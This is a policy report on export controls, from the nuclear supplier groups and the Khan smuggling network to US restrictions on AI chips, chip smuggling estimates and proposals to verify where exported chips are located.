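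None of the groups rests on a treaty. Each member issues its own licences, and the others cannot punish it for a sale they dislike. Every member has to agree before a group changes its list. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia has used this rule to block new entries in the three groups it belongs to (all but the Australia Group). WorldECR (2024) points out that members can hardly expel Russia, since it would not vote for its own removal. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary meeting in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair.

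The groups still do useful routine work, but putting their changes into law takes time. Wassenaar's members agreed on 40 technical recommendations in December 2025, according to the UK Government. In September 2026, the EU announced its update covering the groups' 2025 decisions, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. The EU published the update in November, almost a year after the Wassenaar meeting.

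Some Wassenaar members now adopt export controls without waiting for Russia to agree. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception for exports of certain new technologies to countries with equivalent controls. By then 11 countries, nine of them in Europe, had adopted or announced such controls, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The controls cover items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, which Wassenaar's members had discussed but could not add to the group's control list. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that a growing number of states and the EU have since introduced controls in the same way.

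Export controls agreed among a small group of allies work well when those countries make nearly all of the product, as with the most advanced chipmaking machines, but less well for goods with many makers. China, the world's largest manufacturer, belongs to only one of the four supplier groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to join the other three in the 2000s, but members doubted its record on proliferation, and China's interest faded. A small group of allies can write rules faster than the supplier groups, but it has no more influence over Chinese factories than they do.

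### The Khan network

The most damaging nuclear smuggling network began with a leak from Europe's enrichment industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, British, Dutch and German partners founded the uranium enrichment company Urenco in 1971. A Dutch subcontractor employed the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan and let him translate secret centrifuge designs. The Dutch authorities became suspicious of him in 1975 but did not arrest him, and he returned to Pakistan at the end of the year. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so that the agency could follow him.

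European governments failed to stop their companies from equipping Pakistan's enrichment plant. The companies sold Pakistan steel tubes, vacuum valves and electrical equipment, often legally, because the control lists of the time named complete centrifuges but few of their parts. Governments added more parts in the 1980s, but by then Pakistan could enrich uranium.

From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They spread the work among countries so that no single licensing office saw the whole order. A trading company in Dubai received parts and shipped them on under false descriptions. A Malaysian factory made thousands of components, and its owners said they had thought these were for the oil and gas industry. Engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa supplied other components. Malaysia and the United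 Arab Emirates were outside the supplier groups and had no general law controlling exports of such goods. Malaysian police concluded that the factory had broken no law.

Pakistan failed in a different way. Khan ran a state laboratory guarded by the army, and a licensing system offers little protection when the government that runs it also owns the exporter. The government said he had acted without permission, but many analysts doubt he could have shipped whole centrifuges abroad unless some officials had helped or looked away. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig described states as especially worrying suppliers, partly because they can undermine export controls.

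Intelligence work, rather than export licensing, brought down the network. American and British intelligence had recruited sources inside it, and in October 2003 they tracked a shipment of Malaysian-made parts from Dubai to the German-owned ship *BBC China*. The German and Italian governments had the ship diverted to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed the containers. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. Most of its centrifuge equipment went to the United States, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* in Physics Today.

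Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. Courts in Europe and South Africa convicted several of his suppliers, but most served little or no time beyond their detention before trial.

### Resolution 1540

Khan's network had used countries outside the supplier groups, and only the UN Security Council could impose duties on all of them at once. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. Governments must not support non-state groups or individuals who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for such people to make, acquire, move or use them. They must also account for and guard dangerous materials, police their borders, and control exports. The export rules must cover brokers, finance, goods in transit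 and the final user, the areas Khan's associates had exploited.

Many countries passed such laws afterwards, including Pakistan in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, although American pressure also played a part. The resolution's weakness is that it requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them or providing a control list. A committee collects national reports and arranges help for governments that ask for it, but it cannot inspect anyone or impose penalties. A country can therefore pass a good law without having customs officers who can recognise controlled goods such as centrifuge parts.

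### Delay or prevention

A determined government may not need to buy centrifuges, as Khan's customers did. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge of the kind engineers developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, examined how centrifuges were developed in 20 countries, along with previously secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 of the countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In his view, access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because countries' industries improved while the machines stayed the same.

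If Kemp is right, export controls also give much less warning. A government that makes its own parts sends no suspicious orders abroad, and a small centrifuge plant is hard to detect by other means. Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into reducing the demand for nuclear weapons.

His evidence shows what is possible better than what is likely. A study of countries that developed centrifuges provides less evidence about those that gave up early or never tried because the task looked too hard. Building a laboratory machine is also much easier than running a plant with thousands of them reliably for years, and Iran, Libya and North Korea all chose to buy from Khan rather than start with a simple design of their own. They may have overestimated the difficulty, but that mistake would still have made the controls more effective.

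In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Lisa Langdon Koch examines how controls affect programmes they fail to stop. She argues that governments denied an import have to find another supplier or learn to make the item themselves, and that the resulting delays and failures can change the course of a programme. Her argument is compatible with much of what Kemp found, because a country may be able to build a centrifuge without imports but take years longer to do it.

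In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took about 17 years. The slowdown roughly coincides with the first supplier controls, but Hymans mainly blames leaders who managed their projects badly by interfering with their scientists. The later group also included poorer countries with weaker institutions. There are too few cases to tell how many of the ten extra years were due to export controls.

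Statistical studies have the same problem of few cases. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) compares countries over the second half of the twentieth century and finds that those that received sensitive nuclear help, such as enrichment technology, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that did not. This suggests that imports matter, which supports controls. But governments that badly want a bomb are also the most likely to seek help, and statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the help from the effect of that motivation. Libya bought large numbers of parts from Khan but never had a working enrichment plant, so imports alone are not enough.

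Even if controls only cause delay, the delay can be very valuable. Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of ending because of exposure, a new government or a loss of interest. It then has a 48 per cent chance of lasting seven years (0.9⁷) and a 17 per cent chance of lasting 17 years (0.9¹⁷). The benefit depends on governments using the time, and it shrinks as smugglers learn. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that officials usually react to new smuggling methods after networks have adopted them.

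On balance, the evidence suggests that export licensing slows nuclear weapons programmes in states that depend on foreign technology, but prevents a bomb mainly when something else ends the programme during the delay. It offers much less protection against a patient government with a competent engineering industry.

### The fairness objection

Many developing countries see the supplier groups as clubs of rich states that keep useful technology for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, yet a few dozen suppliers decide among themselves what to sell. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) calls this perception a "birth defect" of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which critics regard as a tool of the "haves" against the "have nots".

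The suppliers have not always followed their own principles. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's first nuclear test, exempted India from its rule that customers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the exemption gave it much of the same trade as countries that had given up nuclear weapons. Britain also exempts citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allies from the clearance that students and researchers from most countries need before working on certain sensitive subjects. It refused 1,343 requests for clearance in 2025, about 4.5 per cent of those it decided.

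Suppliers reply that controls make trade possible, because a company will sell a reactor or a fermenter more readily if it trusts the buyer. The UK Government describes the nuclear and chemical groups' guidelines in this way. Britain refused only 3.6 per cent of the individual licence applications it completed in 2025, but that figure leaves out sales that companies never attempted because they expected a refusal or a long wait. A better reply is that poor countries also suffer when weapons spread. Stricter chemical controls would have protected Iranians first, although Iran is now one of their critics. India and Mexico, which once suspected the groups of blocking their development, later joined some of them.

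The suppliers' case is weakest when they use controls for purposes other than security. SIPRI notes that the groups' rules are supposed to apply to every destination for shared security reasons. But since 2018 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China partly to keep its technological lead, and under Donald Trump it has also used export controls as leverage in trade talks. China has responded with controls on critical minerals. A country that sees both governments trade licences for concessions has less reason to believe that it was refused a licence because of concerns about weapons.

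## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines

Advanced AI chips suit export controls better than most goods on the supplier groups' lists, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's supply, and AMD, Google and Amazon design much of the rest. These American companies do not run their own chip factories, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all their AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon.

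The finest patterns on a chip need extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is about a fourteenth of that used by the previous generation of machines. Extreme ultraviolet machines produce this light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs well over $100 million, so it would be very hard to smuggle.

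The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because its export rules also cover foreign products made with American software or equipment, and every advanced chip factory uses some. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes do without extreme ultraviolet machines by exposing each layer several times on older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

These controls also differ from nuclear ones in what counts as success. A government that enriches uranium with 1960s centrifuges can still build a bomb, whereas a company that trains AI models on old chips can get a capable model but falls behind rivals whose chips improve every year. American chip controls aim mainly to keep China behind, which is easier than denying it any particular capability.

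### Scoring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the limit of 4,800. Chips usually perform about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so a company cannot lower the score much by quoting a chip's 8-bit speed.

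A manufacturer could still divide a powerful chip into several small ones that each score less than 4,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added a second test, which divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is restricted if the result is 5.92 or more. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its result is about 19.

Nvidia designed several chips to stay within the export limits. The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the data link on two of its chips, left their processing speed almost unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The 2023 rule removed the data-link threshold,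 so exporting either chip to China required a licence.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Data link (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
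| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Restricted |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. The formula measured only processing speed, but the H20 could read its memory faster than an H100, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s.

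### From tighter rules to H200 sales

BIS says the 2022 and 2023 rules aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. In December 2024 it extended the controls on chipmaking equipment and began controlling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued its broadest rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with few limits for close allies, quotas for most other countries and a near-ban for China and other adversaries. It would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. Chip companies and many governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

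The administration then loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In December 2025 it announced plans to allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. Under the rule that followed in January 2026, BIS considers applications case by case if a chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the newer Blackwell chips exceed them.

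An exporter must certify that its sales will not delay American orders and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American users. The Chinese buyer must also keep unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s under these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year. They doubt that American officials could check how buyers used the chips in China.

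Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved only some imports, told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and sometimes made them buy Chinese chips as well. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under the licences by December 2026.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The diffusion rule had moved an older requirement, which covered sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, to a different part of the regulations. When BIS decided not to enforce the rule, it unintentionally left some exporters asking whether the older requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some Chinese firms obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

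On 31 May 2026, two days after an anonymous memo about the gap began circulating in Washington, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell these chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever that company is located. The agency maintained that this had been the law since November 2023, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. But legitimate data centres could keep using the chips they already had, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

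Some officials privately disagreed with BIS about whether a gap had existed. The January H200 rule supports the agency. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned firms in other countries (Federal Register, 2026), so officials evidently thought then that such sales still needed licences. But a company that reads a public announcement of non-enforcement may not notice a requirement implied by a later rule on another subject, and a control that exporters believe has lapsed stops few sales.

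### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, so neither it nor a subsidiary needs to own them. American export law covered the sale of goods and did not clearly cover this kind of service. The policy paper *2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models this way in South-East Asia.

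On 19 November 2026, BIS tried to close this route by restricting the data centre's supply of chips rather than the rental itself. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that starts with local customers cannot switch to Chinese ones without a licence.

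The limit equals about 760 H100 chips, each with a score of 15,824, which together would draw roughly one megawatt. Analysts cannot reliably pick out a data centre that small in satellite images, so BIS depends on operators to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States are exempt if exporters file regular reports. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are also exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

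BIS added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The government also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. The new rule formally abolished the diffusion rule and, unlike it, sets no fixed quotas for sellers. But several of the countries it singles out would have faced quotas under the diffusion rule.

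A Chinese developer might respond by renting 700 chips at each of ten data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work, but a developer could use separate operators and front companies. Tang and Tran report that some experts thought monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower to catch work divided among ten clusters, or about 76 H100s for the November rule. Cloud companies would then have to check many universities and start-ups, and compare the activity and payment records of different accounts to see whether one customer controlled them.

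Controls on renting the best chips abroad can also give Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled ones. The companies have less reason to rent if H200s are easy to buy. Chips inside the United States pose a separate legal problem, because a Chinese company can use them remotely without anyone exporting anything. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing.

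### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The law would stop an administration from relaxing the controls on its own, as the Trump administration did for the H200.

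The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. It would most affect ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned them from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the ban to a requirement for American permission. Lithography machines need spare parts and frequent adjustment, so a factory that loses its supplier's engineers may gradually lose output from machines it already owns.

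Lawmakers added both bills to the annual defence bill in July 2026, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the measures the last approval they needed.

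On 8 December, negotiators released the final text of the defence bill, which included all three measures. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the bill was going to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

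### How many chips smugglers take to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he insisted that the company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Smuggling is easier because American companies have most of their chips made abroad and because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

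The largest known case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors charged one of its founders and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. They allege that the servers went to a company that could not have used most of them, and that brokers then forwarded them to China. The indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the rest went there too.

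Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The other roughly 50,000 are unaccounted for, but this does not prove that they reached China.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of these chips are more powerful than an H100, so the median estimate of their total computing power is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s.

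Epoch AI reached its figures by estimating the same flow from both ends. One calculation starts with court cases and press reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lower this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raise it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected:

total smuggled = detected amount that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

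Suppose 130,000 of the reported H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators detect 25 per cent of all smuggling, the total smuggled is 520,000. If they detect only 10 per cent, it is 1.3 million, and if they detect 80 per cent, it is about 160,000. Epoch AI considers this whole range plausible. Its middle value of 25 per cent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the rate for chip smuggling may be quite different.

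The other calculation multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips. The method follows an earlier study by an American think tank, CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS inferred a total stock of around 100,000 H100s from the quantities on offer, but warned that the data were probably unreliable.

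The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI reused some of their assumptions, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The smuggling cases make it very likely that at least tens of thousands of chips have reached China illegally. The total could be 200,000 or a million, depending mostly on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

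Smuggling also pays well. Epoch AI notes that restricted chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times their normal price. A smuggler could make $50 million to $100 million, before costs, on chips bought for $100 million. If the authorities catch one shipment in four, but only after the sale, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to $400 million to make smuggling unprofitable. The total of all American export-control fines and forfeitures in 2025 fell within that range. Prison also deters smugglers, but mainly those whom American courts can reach.

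### China's chips and models

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 and 3 per cent of the world's. China would then have had roughly 9 per cent of the world total. That share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates the computing power they can use.

Chinese factories supply a small part of China's AI chips. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, a fifth of the number Nvidia legally sold there. Many of Huawei's chips contained silicon made in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei relied on a stockpile of chips from Taiwan's TSMC through 2024 and 2025, but predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will have enough capacity to replace it. The next bottleneck is likely to be high-bandwidth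 memory, which China cannot yet make on a large scale.

Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow by half over that period if Nvidia's tripled. The controls may therefore preserve an American lead without stopping China from reaching a given level of capability a little later, especially if models need less computing power over time.

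The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead, but says such estimates are uncertain. It attributes the narrow gap to smuggled and rented chips, and to "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic also acknowledges that Chinese companies have excellent researchers. Nobody has shown how much each factor contributes.

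### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the main thing Chinese developers lack. Executives at China's leading AI companies have publicly blamed the export controls for chip shortages. Better algorithms help, but researchers need chips to run the experiments that find them, so a shortage slows that work too. Anthropic argues that stricter enforcement could widen the American lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028, which would leave more time for safety work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese companies.

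Opponents argue that the controls give Huawei customers it could not otherwise win. If Chinese companies could buy better chips from Nvidia, they would have less reason to put up with Huawei's software and help improve it. According to Techkoll, Huang has told Congress that China should be able to buy older American technology so that it keeps depending on American infrastructure. Nvidia would profit from those sales, so Huang, like Anthropic, is not neutral. Tang and Tran make a similar argument about monitoring, that Chinese buyers who have to disclose more about how they use American chips have more reason to switch to Chinese ones.

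China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and launched its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it later restricted the H200 as well. Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales are not changing China's push to replace American technology. This weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent. But China may be refusing American chips partly because the earlier controls showed that the United States could cut off the supply. If so, ending the controls now would not undo that effect.

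Both sides could also be right, because controls could hold back Chinese AI for several years while giving Huawei the money and experience to catch up later. A chip ban creates demand for Chinese chips. Restrictions on chipmaking machines are meant to keep Huawei from catching up by limiting how many of those chips SMIC can make. The argument that controls speed up self-sufficiency is therefore strongest where chip controls are strict and machine controls are loose.

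Over the next few years, the number of good chips SMIC gets from each wafer and the amount of high-bandwidth memory Chinese companies can make would help decide between the two views. If both rise quickly despite restrictions on machines and servicing, the controls are failing to contain the industry they helped to finance. If Huawei remains short of chips even with guaranteed customers and state money, machines are the main limit, as supporters believe.

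If Chinese companies placed large orders for American chips when both governments left them free to choose, that would suggest the controls had been creating Huawei's market. Sales of the H20 and H200 cannot settle this, because Beijing interfered with them.

The November rule could show how much Chinese AI models depend on access to chips. If the rule reduces the computing power that Chinese companies rent, and smuggling does not make up the difference, their models should fall further behind within a year or two. If the gap does not widen, either computing power matters less than supporters of the controls think, or distillation is making up for the loss. But it will be hard to tell unless someone can measure how many chips Chinese companies are using, including those hidden behind front companies in other countries.

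## Checking where exported chips are and limiting their use

American officials rarely know where an AI chip goes after its first foreign buyer receives it. BIS can't visit enough buyers to track hundreds of thousands of chips, and smugglers can fake serial numbers. Several proposals would therefore collect evidence from the chips themselves. Most would only establish roughly where a chip is, but some would also slow it down or disable it when its owner breaks a rule.

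### How a delay check works

The leading proposal for locating chips relies on the time a signal takes to cross a network. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, describes this as much harder to fake than satellite positioning, which someone can spoof for about $200 and which may not work inside a data centre.

The check needs a trusted server in a known place, which researchers call a landmark, and a secret key stored in the chip. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip uses its key to compute a digital signature for that number and sends the signature back. The landmark then checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the manufacturer has registered. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a device holding that chip's secret key, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The landmark also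 times the exchange:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. In 5 milliseconds a signal can cover 1,000 km, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 500 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight, routers add delays and the chip needs time to compute the signature.

Someone cheating can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out, and an unusually large area is suspicious. The 500 km limit assumes that the signal went through fibre. Radio signals in air travel about 50% faster, which would raise the limit to 750 km. IAPS warns that private fibre lines are faster than the ordinary internet, so a verifier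 who assumes ordinary internet delays could underestimate the distance.

One reply shows only that the chip is within a circle around the landmark server, so it often takes several landmarks to narrow the area enough. Suppose a chip answers a server in Bangkok in 10 milliseconds. It must be within 1,000 km of Bangkok, but that circle includes a corner of southern China. If the same chip answers a server in Singapore in 18 milliseconds, it must also be within 1,800 km of Singapore, which rules out all of mainland China.

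It is easier to show that a chip is outside China when it is far from the Chinese border. The nearest Chinese territory is about 1,100 km from Tokyo, so a chip that answers a Tokyo server in less than 11 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in less than 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS estimates that a system meant only to show that chips are outside restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

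### When the key leaks or the chip goes silent

The delay check depends on the secret key never leaving the chip. If a smuggler copied the key into an ordinary computer near the landmark, that computer could answer every challenge while the chip worked in China. Forwarding the challenges to China would not help the smuggler, because the extra distance would delay the replies.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. A real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

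A smuggler can also keep a chip offline so that it never responds to the check. Officials could not tell from this alone that the chip had been smuggled, because some legitimate chips would also not respond after breaking down or being isolated by their owners for security. The check also does little about chips that have already been smuggled, since their new owners have no reason to install the necessary software. It would work best if manufacturers registered every chip before sale and owners had to explain any long period without a response.

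### Comparing pings with inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared delay checks with the alternatives in an October 2026 study. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise described five families of method:

- inspectors visit the data centre
- owners mail chips to an inspector
- owners show the chips on video
- companies use inventory software to keep track of them
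- the chips are located electronically, by satellite signals, nearby networks or "pings", as the study calls delay checks

The CSET researchers judged whether each method was accurate enough, secure against cheating, and repeatable, and whether officials could verify its result. Only visits and pings met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. Video, for example, is cheaper than a visit, but a smuggler could stage the scene or generate it with AI, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes.

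The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios and estimated what visits and pings would cost in each one and how many diverted chips they would find. Visits did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

Pings can catch more smugglers than site visits for the same money because they can cover every site. Suppose 500 foreign data centres have bought controlled chips and ten have secretly sent theirs to China. If a visit costs $20,000, inspectors with $1 million can visit 50 sites chosen at random and should expect to catch one of the ten. For the same $1 million, pings could cover all 500 sites and would catch two smugglers even if the other eight defeated the check.

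In this example, visits would do better only if more than nine in ten smugglers could defeat the pings. The CSET result also depends on an assumed failure rate for pings, which nobody has measured against real smugglers. Feldgoise said that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them mainly to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. The CSET researchers recommend that BIS accept any method that meets their four criteria and use visits to follow up suspicious cases.

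### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a founder of Supermicro, Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

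In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had diverted the chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo. Commerce could choose among periodic inspections, periodic statements from an American or otherwise trusted company that controls the chips, pings, and other methods it considers good enough. It could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

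| Deadline after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to use |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes rules |
| 1 year | Final rules require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | Commerce assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after that assessment | Commerce may require them |

The final defence bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). It requires businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Negotiators softened at least one of the other chip measures, so some of the June terms may not be in the final bill.

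Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the requirements are too weak. "Periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. To prevent such preparation, New START inspectors kept their choice of base secret until they landed. Commerce could write a similar rule for chips, since "periodic" inspections can be unannounced, but the June text does not require it to.

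Rehman also points out that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days, rather than a year, to require basic mechanisms. If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, basic checks could wait until December 2027 under the June timetable, and stronger ones until about the end of 2030. Lawmakers also loosened the duty to report problems. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, but the June version says only that the rule "may" do so.

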